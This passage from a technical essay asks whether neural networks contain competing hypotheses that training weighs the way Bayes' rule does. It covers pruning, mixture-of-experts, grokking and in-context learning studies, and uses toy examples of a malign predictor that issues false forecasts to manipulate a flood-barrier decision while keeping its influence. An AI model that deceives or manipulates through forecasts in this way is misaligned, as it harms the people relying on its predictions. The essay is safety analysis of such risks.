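For C, the argument is that training receives no signal about harm, so it could favour dangerous networks only by accident. The digit experiment gives some idea of how large such accidents can be. All its networks fit the training data perfectly, so they were roughly in one band, but SGD reached one group of functions at least fifteen times as often as the random-network posterior would. A factor of fifteen would hardly matter if R were one in a billion. Nobody knows whether the factor stays that small for large networks or for dangerous functions.

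The proposal also makes demanding assumptions about its target. It assumes realizability and informative data, and that nobody has chosen the data or the prior to cause harm. Bengio and colleagues suggest a prior that favours short descriptions and suppose that harmful mechanisms occupy a small part of it, which the malign-prior argument disputes. They separately assume that the exact posterior would be safe behind the guardrail. They also exclude harm from honest mistakes. They have specified what the step that separates facts from claims must achieve, but have not yet supplied an algorithm for it.

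Even a perfect version would limit malign hypotheses less tightly than the Bayesian learner in the rain example does. The network learns from a fixed set of data, and events after its release can only enter the data for a later training run. This rule protects against a network that gains by influencing the world. But if a malign hypothesis had a share of the posterior, it would keep that share after a false forecast until someone trained the next network.

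## Pruning experiments: whether a network contains competing hypotheses

The budget argument requires the network to contain separate hypotheses, as it would on one popular view of training. On this view, a large network starts out as a collection of subnetworks, each a subset of the weights that could act as a predictor. A few happen to start with useful values, and training mainly strengthens those and weakens the rest. The subnetworks would then serve as hypotheses, and their initial strengths as a prior.

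If that were right, much of the Bayesian analysis might carry over to networks. One concern from that analysis would carry over too, because a process that only selects among existing subnetworks could have a malign one available from the first step.

### Demski's one-neuron tickets

Demski used this picture to extend the argument about hypotheses that make the world unpredictable for rival hypotheses. In Demski's deliberately simplified network, the second-to-last layer has one neuron for each subnetwork, or "ticket". Gradient descent sets how much the output depends on each of these neurons. It does little inside the tickets except reinforce good ones and weaken bad ones.

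One ticket is malign and sometimes passes on a false forecast that serves its manipulation. Gradient descent lowers its influence after those rounds, but the ticket is the best predictor overall, so it gains more influence from the other rounds than it loses. Its manipulation also creates situations that the other tickets predict badly, which keeps their influence low.

Even without manipulation, the budget in such a network differs from the Bayesian one. Suppose Accurate and Malign are the only tickets, each adds to the logit of rain with a coefficient of 0.5, and the learning rate is 0.1. Both normally give rain a probability of 0.9, and it rains on 90 percent of ordinary days. On three widely spaced days, Malign instead gives rain a probability of 0.01, but it rains.

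| | Bayesian mixture's forecast (equal starting weights) | Ticket network's forecast | Malign's coefficient beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| First false forecast | 0.46 | 0.23 | 0.50 |
| Second false forecast | 0.89 | 0.64 | 0.24 |
| Third false forecast | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.12 |

The first false forecast cuts Malign's coefficient from 0.50 to about 0.15. The network's forecast of rain on ordinary days then falls below 0.9. Since both tickets make the same forecast on those days, gradient descent raises both coefficients equally until the network forecasts 0.9 again, which brings Malign's coefficient back up to 0.24. In the Bayesian learner, Malign never regains any of its lost weight relative to Accurate by making the same forecasts. With the town's threshold of 0.75, Malign's false forecasts keep the flood barrier open twice instead of once.

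Demski cautioned against relying on the analogy. Gradient descent may approximate Bayesian learning in some sense, but it gradually modifies one hypothesis, whereas a Bayesian learner lets many compete.

One commenter could not see how tickets could fight, especially on a fixed training set, where the examples stay the same whatever the network predicts. The commenter also thought that gradient descent would presumably remove a neuron's bad contributions, and was unsure where in the network the tickets were. Demski agreed that the argument does not apply to a training set that offers no opportunity for manipulation, and said that it matters most for online learning, where the learner keeps updating on a world that its forecasts may affect. Demski added that developers may train networks that keep learning after training, for instance by storing information in a memory, and that such a network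 could have the same problem inside the learning strategy it acquired.

Another commenter suggested an intermediate case, in which the learner picks the training examples that would most reduce its uncertainty. Subnetworks might then gain by steering the choice toward examples that suit them. The commenter doubted that this was always bad, because a subnetwork that does unusually well on some examples must have captured something true about them, unless the network itself created those facts.

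All of this presupposes that there are tickets.

### Train, prune, rewind, retrain

Frankle and Carbin (2018), in *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, made a narrower claim than the one the safety debate borrowed. They proposed that a dense network with random starting weights contains a much smaller subnetwork that, trained alone from those same starting weights, matches the full network's accuracy in no more training steps. Their procedure has four steps:

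1. Give a network random weights and record them.
2. Train the network.
3. Remove the weights that ended up closest to zero.
4. Return the surviving weights to their recorded starting values and train what is left.

They usually repeated this cycle many times and removed about 20 percent of the surviving weights in each round.

"The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis" reports pruning a network with 266,000 weights that classified handwritten digits. A subnetwork with 21 percent of the weights, trained from their original starting values, reached its lowest validation loss 38 percent sooner than the full network. A subnetwork with 3.6 percent of the weights, fewer than 10,000, still did about as well as the full network. When the 21 percent subnetwork kept the same connections but started from new random values, it took 2.5 times as long to learn and was half a percentage point less accurate.

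The starting values therefore matter, as they should if they act as a prior. But the winning ticket is not a finished predictor before training, since its weights moved further during training than the other weights did. Frankle and Carbin also conjectured that SGD itself finds and trains a well-initialised subnetwork, but said they had not shown this empirically.

The safety argument depends on that conjecture. As a commenter on a later essay about lottery tickets put it, the experiment shows only that the subnetwork *could* train well in isolation, and its weights may change differently when the rest of the network is present. For example, a unit might receive +3 from the ticket's weights and −4 from all the others. The sum is negative in the full network, so the unit outputs 0, but in the pruned network it outputs 3. The ticket's forecast in isolation may therefore be one that the full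 network never computed, in which case gradient descent could not have rewarded or penalised it.

The researchers also use the trained weights to choose the ticket (step 3), so the pattern of surviving connections already contains information from the data. Frankle and Carbin thought this pattern probably encodes a bias suited to the task. If so, some of what looks like a lucky start is a result of learning.

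Another commenter read the experiment more favourably. On this reading, because the ticket trains well without the removed weights, weights that end up useless were apparently useless from the beginning, rather than necessary for reaching the finished network. This inference is reasonable for the digit network but fails for larger ones.

### Larger networks need a head start

In deeper networks, Frankle and Carbin found winning tickets only after they lowered the learning rate or raised it gradually at the start. In *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2019), Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues tested four standard image networks at their usual settings. When they returned the weights that survived pruning to their starting values, the subnetworks performed worse than the full networks and no better than randomly pruned ones. The subnetworks matched the full networks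 when the weights were returned to their values from shortly after training began.

| Network | Accuracy lost when rewound to the start (percentage points) | Approximate rewinding point that works (share of training) |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20 | 3.2 | 0.8% |
| VGG-16 | 2.8 | 1.6% |
| ResNet-50 | 2.4 | 5.5% |
| Inception-v3 | 2.4 | 3.5% |

The weights that pruning later removes must therefore help the remaining weights during that first stretch of training, since the remaining weights don't train as well through it alone. The rewound subnetworks no longer start from random values, so Frankle and colleagues stop calling them "winning tickets".

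Their explanation involves the noise in SGD. They trained two copies of a network from the same weights with the data in different orders, then blended the copies' final weights in various proportions. They called the network stable if the blends performed as well as the copies. When the copies started from random weights, all the networks except the smallest were unstable, and some blends did no better than guessing. ResNet-20 became stable after 3 percent of its training and ResNet-50 after 20 percent. At these extreme levels of pruning, the subnetworks matched the full network only if they were stable.

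For the budget argument, this means that the solution training reaches depends on both the random starting weights and the order of the data early in training. The results don't rule out that the network assembles its hypotheses in the first few percent of training and selects among them afterwards. But gradient descent would then have produced the prior, and nobody could infer it from the distribution of random weights. A malign hypothesis could also gain its starting advantage during the unstable phase, before any budget applied to it.

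### Good subnetworks without training

Other experiments looked for subnetworks that work without any training of their weights. Zhou, Lan and colleagues (2019), in *Deconstructing Lottery Tickets*, found masks (choices of which weights to keep) that work on an untrained random network. The masked networks correctly classified 86 percent of handwritten digits and 41 percent of the small photographs in a standard ten-category test, where guessing would get about 10 percent.

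In *What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?* (2019), Ramanujan, Wortsman and colleagues found a subnetwork inside a randomly weighted Wide ResNet-50 that matched a trained ResNet-34 on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The subnetwork had fewer weights than the trained network. To find it, they gave every weight a score and used only the highest-scoring weights in each layer. SGD adjusted the scores and never changed the weights.

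Malach, Yehudai and colleagues (2020) proved in *Proving the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* that a large enough random network very probably contains good subnetworks before training. For any target network whose weights stay within certain bounds, a random network that is twice as deep and sufficiently wide very probably contains a subnetwork whose output is close to the target's on every allowed input. The proof approximates each of the target's weights with a path through two random weights whose product is near the desired value. With enough spare paths, such a product almost certainly exists. The required width grows only polynomially with the size of the target and the precision.

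The theorem applies too broadly to support the budget argument. It covers every target network within its bounds, so if one such network computes Accurate's rule and another computes Malign's, a large random network very probably contains close approximations to both, along with countless useless rules. Being present at the start therefore favours neither honest nor malign hypotheses. It is also poor evidence that the network contains a meaningful list of hypotheses, since almost any rule within the bounds would be present too.

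John Wentworth, who writes about the theory of AI alignment, makes the point with an example that doesn't involve probability. In his example, many parallel links, with weights of 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, connect every pair of units in a network. Deleting links can leave any whole-number total weight between any two units, so the network "contains" every circuit of its size with such weights. Yet it seems wrong to say that the network contains anything useful. The information lies in the choice of which links to delete, and making that choice is the learning. Zhou and colleagues say that masking behaves like training, and Malach and colleagues show that finding the best mask is, in general, computationally hard.

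Ramanujan and colleagues' search involves selection and a kind of competition, since a weight can enter the subnetwork only by displacing another. But the competitors are single weights, and ordinary training doesn't score weights or delete them. Wentworth argued that there is no reason for ordinary SGD to find these subnetworks, because before pruning, no unit in a hidden dog-detecting subnetwork responds noticeably to dogs, so the gradient has nothing to strengthen. Another participant thought this was overstated, since each weight belongs to many subnetworks, good and bad, and its gradient might reflect its relative contribution to each kind. On that view, training does select among subnetworks, but it spreads credit across so many that none has its own limited amount of influence.

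Malach and colleagues also compare removing single weights with removing whole units. In a network with one hidden layer, removing whole units is equivalent to leaving the hidden units random and training only the output weights. This is much weaker than removing single weights, and cannot efficiently imitate even one trained unit, such as unit A in the small rain network. Demski's model resembles this weaker method, because gradient descent there mostly sets the output weights and leaves the tickets alone. The theorem concerns shallow networks, and a deep ticket could compute more. Still, tickets with random contents would probably predict poorly, and a ticket with "a sophisticated manipulative strategy", as Demski imagines it, would be surprising to find in random weights. Training would presumably have to build it, and a model based on selection leaves that out.

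### Wentworth's revision

In *Updating the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, Wentworth keeps the idea of selection but proposes that the tickets lie in the network's parameter tangent space. He doubts that networks start with subcircuits that recognise dogs: "Modern neural networks are big, but not that big."

Write f(x, θ) for the network's output on input x with weights θ, and θ₀ for the random starting weights. If training changes the weights by a small amount Δθ, the output is approximately

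F(x) = f(x, θ₀) + Δθ · (df/dθ)(x, θ₀)

The last term multiplies the change in each weight by the rate at which that weight affects the output, and adds the products. Each possible Δθ gives one function F. The tangent space is the set of all these functions, and each function is a ticket.

The small rain network has six weights, so Δθ is a list of six numbers. For the single SGD step in the introduction, the formula predicts that the total before conversion to a probability rises from 0 to 0.141, which matches the actual total. The match is closer than usual because the leftover terms happen to cancel. Matching one day's observation gives one equation in six unknowns, so infinitely many tickets fit that day but disagree about other days. Large networks also have many tickets that fit all the training data. Drawing on Mingard and colleagues, Wentworth concludes that SGD in effect picks one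 of these at random.

In this version, every ticket is a complete rule from inputs to outputs, as a Bayesian hypothesis should be, and the distribution of random starting weights supplies a prior. A ticket's posterior weight then has a clear meaning, the chance that a training run ends at that ticket. The network holds only one Δθ at a time as it moves through the tangent space during training, so different tickets never contribute to a forecast at the same time. This matches the single draw in the earlier comparison with the mixture and the MAP hypothesis. Wentworth notes that tickets do not all have the same weight, but his model gives no reason to expect the malign ones to have less.

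In this approximation, the network holds many fixed functions of the input at once. Each is the rate at which the network's output changes with one weight. Training adjusts the coefficients on these functions, much as it does for fixed predictors that add to a logit. But a rate of change is not a forecaster, and is neither honest nor malign by itself. The approximation also requires the weights to move very little, and in that regime Woodworth and colleagues' network loses the multiplicative penalty for false forecasts.

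A commenter objected that the first gradient cannot point at the final solution, because with one example of type A and a hundred of type B, it points mostly toward solving B. Wentworth agreed about the gradient but replied that the model doesn't require training to finish in one gradient step. Many small steps can solve the same linear equations. As the errors on B shrink, B contributes less to the gradient and A makes up a larger share of it. The same reasoning suggests that a false forecast on a rare kind of day would be among the last errors that training corrects, and a developer who stopped training early might leave it in place.

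The more serious difficulty is that each unit in the linear model keeps computing what it computed at random initialization, so the model cannot explain how networks learn new features. Asked about testing the idea, Wentworth conceded this and said that linear models generally do worse than real networks, though not by much, and mostly on problems that were not very hard. The neural tangent kernel, the version of this linear model that Mingard and colleagues tested, also reproduced SGD's results imperfectly. If dangerous behaviour requires learned features, such as a model of the training process, then Wentworth's revision leaves out the part of training that produces it.

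### Practical relevance, and tests on language models

Jeffares and van der Schaar (2025), in *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable*, accept that lottery tickets exist broadly but doubt that they matter in practice. To find one, a developer must first train the full network, and success depends heavily on the training settings. Years of work have produced no practical way to identify tickets beforehand. Jeffares and van der Schaar quote Jonathan Frankle, who first proposed the lottery ticket hypothesis, as saying he doesn't think people should be working on it as a research area today. *One Loop, Two Gains* (2026) still describes repeated pruning as the main method for finding tickets and says it requires a lot of computation.

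Their complaint is mostly about efficiency, and a phenomenon that doesn't help reduce computation can still reveal how training works. Jeffares and van der Schaar recommend using such phenomena to test broad theories, and the bag-of-hypotheses picture is one. But the computation these experiments require does limit the evidence. The classic experiments use image classifiers that are tiny by current standards, and fifteen or more complete training runs of a leading language model would be infeasible.

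Recent small-scale work makes it harder to treat a ticket as a fixed set of weights. In *Toy Combinatorial Interpretability Models Reveal Lottery Tickets in Early Feature Space*, Bebchuk and Shavit (2026) studied networks simple enough for researchers to see which logical feature each part encodes. When they retrained a winning ticket, the same family of features often reappeared in a different place. A hypothesis could survive such a move, as a program survives copying, but nobody could then measure its influence by watching a chosen set of weights. In *Bayesian Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, Kuhn, Weyrauch and colleagues (2026) repeated the pruning experiments on Bayesian neural networks, which learn a probability distribution over their weights. They found that models rely on the mask and on the starting weights to varying degrees. In such a network each hypothesis is a complete setting of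 all the weights, so a ticket is a part that many hypotheses share, not a hypothesis itself.

*What's Hidden in a One-layer Randomly Weighted Transformer?* (Shen, Yao and colleagues, 2021) found untrained subnetworks that translate text. The model reused one layer of random weights throughout, with a different mask for each layer. With pretrained word embeddings, it reached 98 percent of a small trained transformer's score on one translation test and 92 percent of a larger one's score on another. Since the same random weights served as different layers depending on the mask, the useful information was again in the mask.

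Adewuyi, Okibe and Ivanov (2026) ran the most direct test on modern language models in *The Multiple Ticket Hypothesis*. They took pretrained Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion weights and trained them further by reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics problems. They let only a random 1 percent of the weights change and tried 20 different selections, any two of which shared only about 1 percent of their weights. Nearly all the selections did as well as training every weight, or better. When they trained fewer weights, performance held up down to roughly 0.05 percent and fell sharply at 0.01 percent. Runs with random selections also collapsed more often than runs that trained every weight.

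The selected weights were never separate hypotheses that could predict on their own, because the other 99 percent of the weights stayed in place and kept working. Adewuyi and colleagues' explanation also suggests that the selections were not competing. They argue that each step of this kind of training can change the model's behaviour in only a few ways that matter, about 44 in the case they measured, and that almost any large random selection of weights can produce all of them. If so, twenty selections with almost no weights in common may all encode the same change. Counting subnetworks would then greatly overstate the number of hypotheses, and a developer who froze the weights that carried a malign behaviour would have little assurance that further training could not recreate it in other weights.

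## Experiments on ensembles and competing circuits

Pruning provides little evidence that a network contains a fixed list of hypotheses. But researchers can identify parts of a network by other methods, measure how much each part contributes to the output, and check whether that contribution rises and falls with predictive success, as posterior weight would. Several groups have done this, mostly for reasons unrelated to safety. None of the parts they studied is malign or plans anything, so their experiments show what changes a part's influence, but not how a malign part would behave.

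### Residual networks and dropout

Each block of a residual network, a common design for image recognition, computes something from its input and adds the result to that input. A signal can therefore pass through a block or skip it, so a network with n blocks has 2^n paths from input to output. Veit, Wilber and Belongie (2016), in *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks*, proposed treating these paths as an implicit ensemble, a single network that behaves like many smaller predictors with their outputs combined.

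They tested this by deleting parts of trained networks without retraining them. In a conventional 15-layer network, deleting any one layer reduced accuracy on small photographs to the level of guessing. In a 110-layer residual network, grouped into 54 blocks, deleting one block usually made no noticeable difference, though the few blocks that shrink the image mattered somewhat more. Deleting ten blocks left only about one path in a thousand, but the network classified roughly 80 percent of the images correctly, compared with 94 percent when intact. Accuracy fell severely only after about twenty deletions, a gradual decline like that of a committee losing members.

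*Multi-Residual Networks* (2016) also supports this reading. Its results suggest that the number of paths matters more than their length. A network only 14 layers deep, with ten parallel functions in each block, had an error rate of 6.42 percent on the same kind of photographs, while two 110-layer residual networks with the same number of weights had error rates of 6.37 and 6.61 percent.

However, an ensemble need not weight its members as a Bayesian would. In the 54-block network, each block lies on half of the 2^54 paths, so gradient descent cannot reduce the influence of one path without changing a vast number of others. Training also acts more strongly on shorter paths. Veit and colleagues found that the gradient shrinks roughly exponentially with the number of blocks it passes through, so nearly all of it comes from paths that use between 5 and 17 blocks, which make up 0.45 percent of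 the total. A network trained with only about 23 randomly chosen blocks at a time, which mostly trains such short paths, did as well as one trained with all its blocks.

The balance between paths can still change during training. *The Loss Surface of Residual Networks* (2016) describes a "dynamic" ensemble and traces the change mainly to a multiplier in batch normalization, a step that rescales the signals inside a block. But many paths share each multiplier, so its value cannot reflect how well any one path has predicted.

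Dropout is even further from Bayesian weighting. At each training step, it switches off a random selection of units, so each step trains a different subnetwork. Veit and colleagues cite a result by Hinton and colleagues that the finished network is equivalent to an average over exponentially many subnetworks. If each of n units has an even chance of being switched off, every subnetwork is selected with probability 2^-n throughout training, so one that predicts badly keeps its share of the average. Training can change what a subnetwork computes, but only by changing weights that it shares with other subnetworks.

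Equal voting would therefore protect the town only as well as a frozen mixture does. It limits a malign forecaster's influence on each forecast, but not the total influence that forecaster can have over time.

Deletion experiments would also be a poor way to find such a forecaster, because they measure average accuracy over ordinary test images. Deleting a block that mattered only on one rare kind of input would barely change that average.

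### Experts that get chosen get better

In a mixture-of-experts model, researchers can read each expert's influence directly. *Outrageously Large Neural Networks* (Shazeer, Mirhoseini et al., 2017) describes language models containing a layer of up to thousands of small networks, called experts. For each position in a text, a gating network gives every expert a score, keeps the few highest scores and converts them into shares with a softmax. The layer's output is the sum of the chosen experts' outputs, each multiplied by that expert's share.

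Without a correction, the gating network tended to settle on the same few experts for every input. An expert that receives more examples improves faster, and the gating network then chooses it more often. The softmax derivation predicted that early leads could grow in this way, and here the lead also determines which experts are trained. An expert with a share of zero on an example contributes nothing to the output, so it receives no gradient from that example. An expert that would have become the best predictor can therefore lose because it started slowly. A Bayesian learner, by contrast, scores every hypothesis on every observation, however little weight the hypothesis has.

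Shazeer and colleagues corrected this with a penalty on unequal shares. They added up each expert's shares over a batch of examples, divided the standard deviation of these totals by their mean, and squared the result. In the rain example, Accurate had about 80 percent of the weight and Malign about 20 percent before the false forecast. The penalty for that split would be 0.36, before the developer scales it. Bayes' rule then moved nearly all the weight to Accurate, which would raise the unscaled penalty to 0.99. A balancing penalty therefore discourages the shift that the budget argument relies on.

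Developers still use such terms. *The Rise of Sparse Mixture-of-Experts* (2026), a survey, describes the same self-reinforcing preference in standard training. It also describes an auxiliary loss that is lowest when every expert receives an equal share of the inputs. A balancing term that is too strong makes the model worse, while one that is too weak leads to unstable training and idle experts. Developers also restrict how many inputs one expert can take because chip memory is limited. An expert's share of the inputs therefore depends partly on how the developer wants to use the hardware.

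This comparison has limits, because experts are specialists and pass on intermediate results rather than forecasts. Shazeer and colleagues found that the experts specialised by grammar and meaning. The balancing penalty applies to the average over a batch, so one of ten experts could have complete control over a tenth of the inputs and none over the rest without incurring any penalty. Balancing would therefore not stop a malign part that needed influence on only one kind of day.

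### A feature that learns first

Influence can also depend on timing in networks without a gate. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the term "gradient starvation" for cases where frequent features slow the learning of rarer ones. In its simplified setting, one feature appears in every example of a class and a second appears in only some of them. Once the network can classify the examples using the first feature, their error is very small, so they provide very little gradient for learning the second.

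Suppose the parts add to the logits, and another part has already raised the predicted probability of rain from 0.5 to 0.99. If it rains, the formula for this case gives a helpful new part a gradient only one-fiftieth as large as it would have received at 0.5.

*Gradient Starvation* (2020) gives a two-dimensional example. A network with 500 hidden units is trained to separate two groups of points, and both the horizontal and vertical positions carry information. In one arrangement, the network uses both. When the points are shifted slightly so that a straight line can separate the groups, the network learns to use only the horizontal position. Longer training didn't change this, nor did dropout, a different optimiser or a penalty on large weights.

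If a malign part learns first and predicts perfectly throughout training, an honest part that would have learned the same task may remain undeveloped. No accurate rival would then be ready when the malign part makes a false forecast. The large error from that forecast would end the honest part's starvation only if training were still going on, and even then the honest part would have to learn almost from scratch. In the town's Bayesian learner, by contrast, Accurate was complete from the start and took over the same evening.

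### Two circuits that both fit the data

The evidence that comes closest to showing separate hypotheses inside one network concerns grokking, in which a network fits its training data perfectly but becomes accurate on new examples only after much more training. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (Varma, Shah and colleagues, 2023) attributes this to two kinds of circuit, meaning parts of a trained network that carry out an identifiable computation. One kind memorises the training examples, and the other applies the general rule. Each maps inputs all the way to logits, so each is a predictor in its own right.

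Their main task was addition modulo 113, in which totals wrap around to zero at 113. Training minimised the usual log loss plus weight decay, a penalty proportional to the sum of the squared weights. A circuit is efficient if it can produce large logits from small weights. Suppose two circuits give every training example the same logits, but the squared weights add up to 400 in the memorising circuit and 100 in the generalising one. If the penalty is 0.0005 times that sum, it is 0.20 for the memorising circuit and 0.05 for the generalising one. Gradient descent can then lower the total loss by strengthening the generalising circuit and weakening the memorising one, even though both predict the training data equally well.

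Networks learn the memorising circuit faster, so it dominates at first, and influence shifts to the generalising circuit once that has developed. Varma and colleagues reproduced this pattern in a simulation with two fixed lookup tables. Each table had an adjustable strength, set by the product of two numbers, so a table with a low starting value grew slowly, as squared weights do. When they made the generalising table learn as quickly as the memorising one, it was strong from the beginning and there was no delayed improvement.

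For a Bayesian learner, two hypotheses that assign the same probabilities to the training data keep the same odds. Ordinary grokking can reasonably be described in Bayesian terms if weight decay acts like a prior against large weights and training is merely slow to find the hypothesis that this prior favoured all along. This description is much less convincing for a second phenomenon, which Varma and colleagues predicted from their theory and then observed.

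A network needs larger weights to memorise more examples, but the weights it needs for the general rule don't grow with the number of examples. Memorising should therefore be more efficient below some critical number of examples. The researchers trained networks to perfect test accuracy on the full dataset, then continued training them on a small subset of the same data. When the subset was smaller than a fairly sharp threshold, test accuracy fell to almost zero, which they call "ungrokking".

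The generalising circuit had made no errors, and the network had already seen the examples missing from the smaller dataset. A Bayesian learner would have kept the evidence from those examples in its posterior weights, so the odds would have stayed the same, but gradient descent kept no record of that evidence. An honest predictor could lose its influence in the same way, just because the developer changed the training data to something that a more efficient rival also fits.

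The final accuracy after ungrokking did not depend on the strength of the weight decay, which is what the theory predicts if only relative efficiency matters. The researchers also looked for networks that end up using both circuits at once. Of 200 training runs near the critical dataset size, at least 6 ended with clearly intermediate accuracy. In one example, the network got 83 percent of the test questions right. Many other runs passed through an intermediate stage before generalising fully. So a network can rely on a blend of two predictors, though this was difficult to produce.

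Merrill, Tsilivis and Shukla (2023), in *A Tale of Two Circuits*, tracked a similar change in individual neurons. Their networks had 1,000 hidden neurons and received strings of 40 values, each +1 or −1. The correct answer was the product of the values at three fixed positions, which the network had to learn from 1,000 examples. At first, a large part of the network controlled its answers. Then the weights of a few neurons grew rapidly while the others decayed, and the network began to answer new examples correctly. By the end, 6 neurons controlled the answers in three of the five runs, and 8 did in the other two.

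Unlike a lottery ticket, which has to be retrained after pruning, this small subnetwork reproduces the full network's answers as it stands, so it is a better candidate for a hypothesis the network really uses. Merrill and colleagues say the change happens "without any disambiguating evidence from the data", since both subnetworks fit the training examples. They also show that four neurons are enough to compute the answer. A prior that simply favoured the fewest neurons would have predicted that solution, but none of their runs found it.

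Weight decay could weaken the case for safety, because a malign part that needed smaller weights than an honest one could gain influence without ever predicting better. It could also strengthen the case, because weights that only produce a false forecast on day eleven do nothing useful before then, and weight decay would gradually shrink them. But this protection requires those weights to be separate from the ones that make the ordinary forecasts, since training would maintain weights that do both.

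Varma and colleagues acknowledge limits to their explanation. Grokking also occurs without weight decay, though more slowly, so something else must be able to favour the generalising circuit. They expect realistic networks to contain many circuits that contribute different skills and vary widely in efficiency and learning speed, rather than two circuits clearly competing to perform the same task.

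### A transformer as a weighted average of two predictors

Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025) provide the best evidence for the Bayesian picture in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*. They studied in-context learning, in which a model adapts to examples in its input without any change to its weights. They trained small transformers on data from tasks simple enough for the researchers to calculate the ideal forecasts exactly.

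In one task, the data come from a collection of urns, each with its own proportions of coloured balls. Every training sequence consists of draws from one urn, and the transformer must predict the next ball. One method, the memorising predictor, stores the proportions of every training urn and averages the urns' predictions, giving more weight to those that better fit the draws so far. Another, the generalising predictor, estimates the proportions from the draws alone, after adding one imaginary ball of each colour. The memorising predictor does better than the generalising predictor on urns from training but worse on new ones.

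The trained transformers behaved like the memorising predictor when there were few urns and like the generalising predictor when there were many. With an intermediate number, their behaviour was close to the generalising predictor's at first and became more like the memorising predictor's as training went on. The other two tasks showed the same pattern.

Wurgaft and colleagues then modelled each transformer's forecast as a weighted average of the two predictors' forecasts. The weights come from a modified version of Bayes' rule:

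log odds of memorising to generalising = γ × N^(1−α) × (difference in average loss) − ln 2 × (K_M^β − K_G^β)

Here N is the amount of training, and the difference in loss is the generalising predictor's average loss minus the memorising predictor's. K_M and K_G are the complexities of the memorising and generalising predictors in bits. True complexity cannot be computed, so the researchers wrote each predictor as a program, compressed the code and its stored data with four standard tools, and used the smallest result. They fitted only three numbers, α, β and γ, to the transformers' forecasts. If α were 0 and β and γ were both 1, the formula would be the ordinary Bayesian one with a simplicity prior.

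They fitted the formula on 80 percent of the combinations of training time and number of tasks, and kept the rest to check it. Each fit covered 11 training runs, with between 4 and 4,096 tasks, and they repeated the fitting for many network widths and task sizes.

| Task | Memorising predictor | Generalising predictor | Match with the transformer's forecasts | Correlation between calculated and observed influence |
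|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balls and urns | Averages the urns from training | Counts the draws so far | 0.97 (rank correlation) | 0.99 |
| Linear regression | Averages the linear rules from training | Fits a new line to the examples | 0.97 (R²) | 0.99 |
| Classification | Recalls labels from training | Copies the labels of similar items in the input | 0.92 (agreement) | 0.98 |

The last column compares the posterior weight from the formula with how close the transformer's forecasts were to each predictor. The match is impressive for three fitted numbers. It also supports Cohen's suggestion that a single network might in effect average several models in one forward pass. The digit experiment could not test this idea.

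The formula also matches Bayesian updating when two predictors have equal loss. Their odds stay fixed at a level set by their complexity. This seems to conflict with grokking, where influence shifts between circuits that both fit the data. The training data may explain the difference. The transformers here received newly generated sequences throughout, while the grokking networks kept training on a fixed set of examples after fitting them, which left weight decay as a major force.

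### How the model discounts data

The fitted changes to Bayes' rule greatly affect the budget argument. The exponent on N makes evidence accumulate more slowly than data. If α were 0.5, a hundred times more training would count as only ten times more evidence. A single observation would also count for less the later it arrived. If Malign lost the full 6.5 bits for its false forecast at step 1,000, it would lose 0.65 bits for the same forecast at step 100,000. The later forecast would reduce Malign's odds against Accurate by about a third instead of by a factor of 90.

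The formula describes average losses over many sequences, so applying it to the effect of one disastrous forecast, as this calculation does, is a stretch. But Wurgaft and colleagues found that the formula needed the discount, because without it the formula predicted much too fast a shift to memorising.

The researchers also needed the exponent β, because the plain simplicity prior penalised complexity far too heavily. This bears on the old dispute about whether a treacherous model might be 100 bits shorter than an honest one. If β were 0.5, and the treacherous model were 10,000 bits long and the honest one 10,100, the treacherous model's prior advantage would shrink from a factor of about 10^30 to a factor of about 1.4, or half a bit. The honest model's advantage would shrink equally if it were the shorter one. The penalty weakened further as the researchers widened the networks, so larger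 models may be more likely to learn complicated predictors, whether honest or malign.

Another, more troubling departure is that, with a constant learning rate, the memorising predictor's influence often levelled off before it reached 100 percent, even though it had the lower loss and should have taken over completely according to the formula. The inferior predictor kept some influence that further evidence did not remove. Gradually lowering the learning rate sometimes fixed this, but the fix was fragile. In the regression task, it worked when the rate first rose to its full value over 500 steps, but failed when the rise took 5,000.

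The formula applies only after an initial period of training. To fit three of the classification settings, the researchers multiplied the generalising predictor's code size by five because compression had given an inaccurate estimate of its complexity. They tested the formula only on sequences from the training tasks. Like the digit experiment, these tests did not include inputs unlike any in training, where a malign predictor would be most likely to differ.

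### Updating within a single input

The urn experiment involves two levels of Bayesian learning, which offer different protection. Within one sequence, the memorising predictor updates at the full Bayesian rate. If one remembered urn has 10 percent blue balls and another has 50 percent, drawing a blue ball cuts the odds of the first urn against the second by a factor of five. A transformer that behaves like this predictor makes the same adjustment even after training has ended, because its frozen weights contain a procedure for updating.

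In the formula, the balance between the memorising and generalising predictors depends on the length of training and the number of tasks, not on the current sequence. If one of these predictors were malign, its false forecasts after release would not change its influence. A deployed model might therefore have an influence budget for rival explanations of the current text, but none for the methods it uses to weigh those explanations.

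### Rivals that share parts

Wurgaft and colleagues treat the transformer as a black box, so their results don't show whether it contains two separate predictors. Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025), in *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, opened up a similar network and found that its rival strategies overlapped. ("Strategy" here just means a way of computing the answer.)

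Their transformer had two layers. Each input contained two labelled handwritten characters, followed by a third character to label. One of the first two always belonged to the same class as the third, so the network could use an in-context strategy of copying the matching character's label. Each class also kept the same label throughout training, so the network could memorise labels instead. It finally adopted a hybrid strategy, recalling the label from training but choosing only between the two labels in the input.

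To see which strategy determined the network's output, the researchers swapped the two labels in the input. The network followed the swapped labels early in training and later answered from memory. From about 3 million to 20 million training sequences, both strategies were present and the balance gradually shifted toward memory.

The shift happened almost entirely in the first layer. In both strategies, the second layer found the right label and copied it to the output. Replacing the second layer with the one from the end of training barely changed the network's behaviour at any point after the earliest stage.

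This sharing helped the in-context strategy to appear. When Singh and colleagues changed the labels at random from one input to the next, only the in-context strategy could work, and the network struggled to learn it. On the original data, where memory also worked, the in-context strategy appeared quickly. Giving the network with random labels a finished second layer from the original run solved the problem. A second layer from a network that had never been able to use the in-context strategy also helped, provided it came from around the middle of that network's training.

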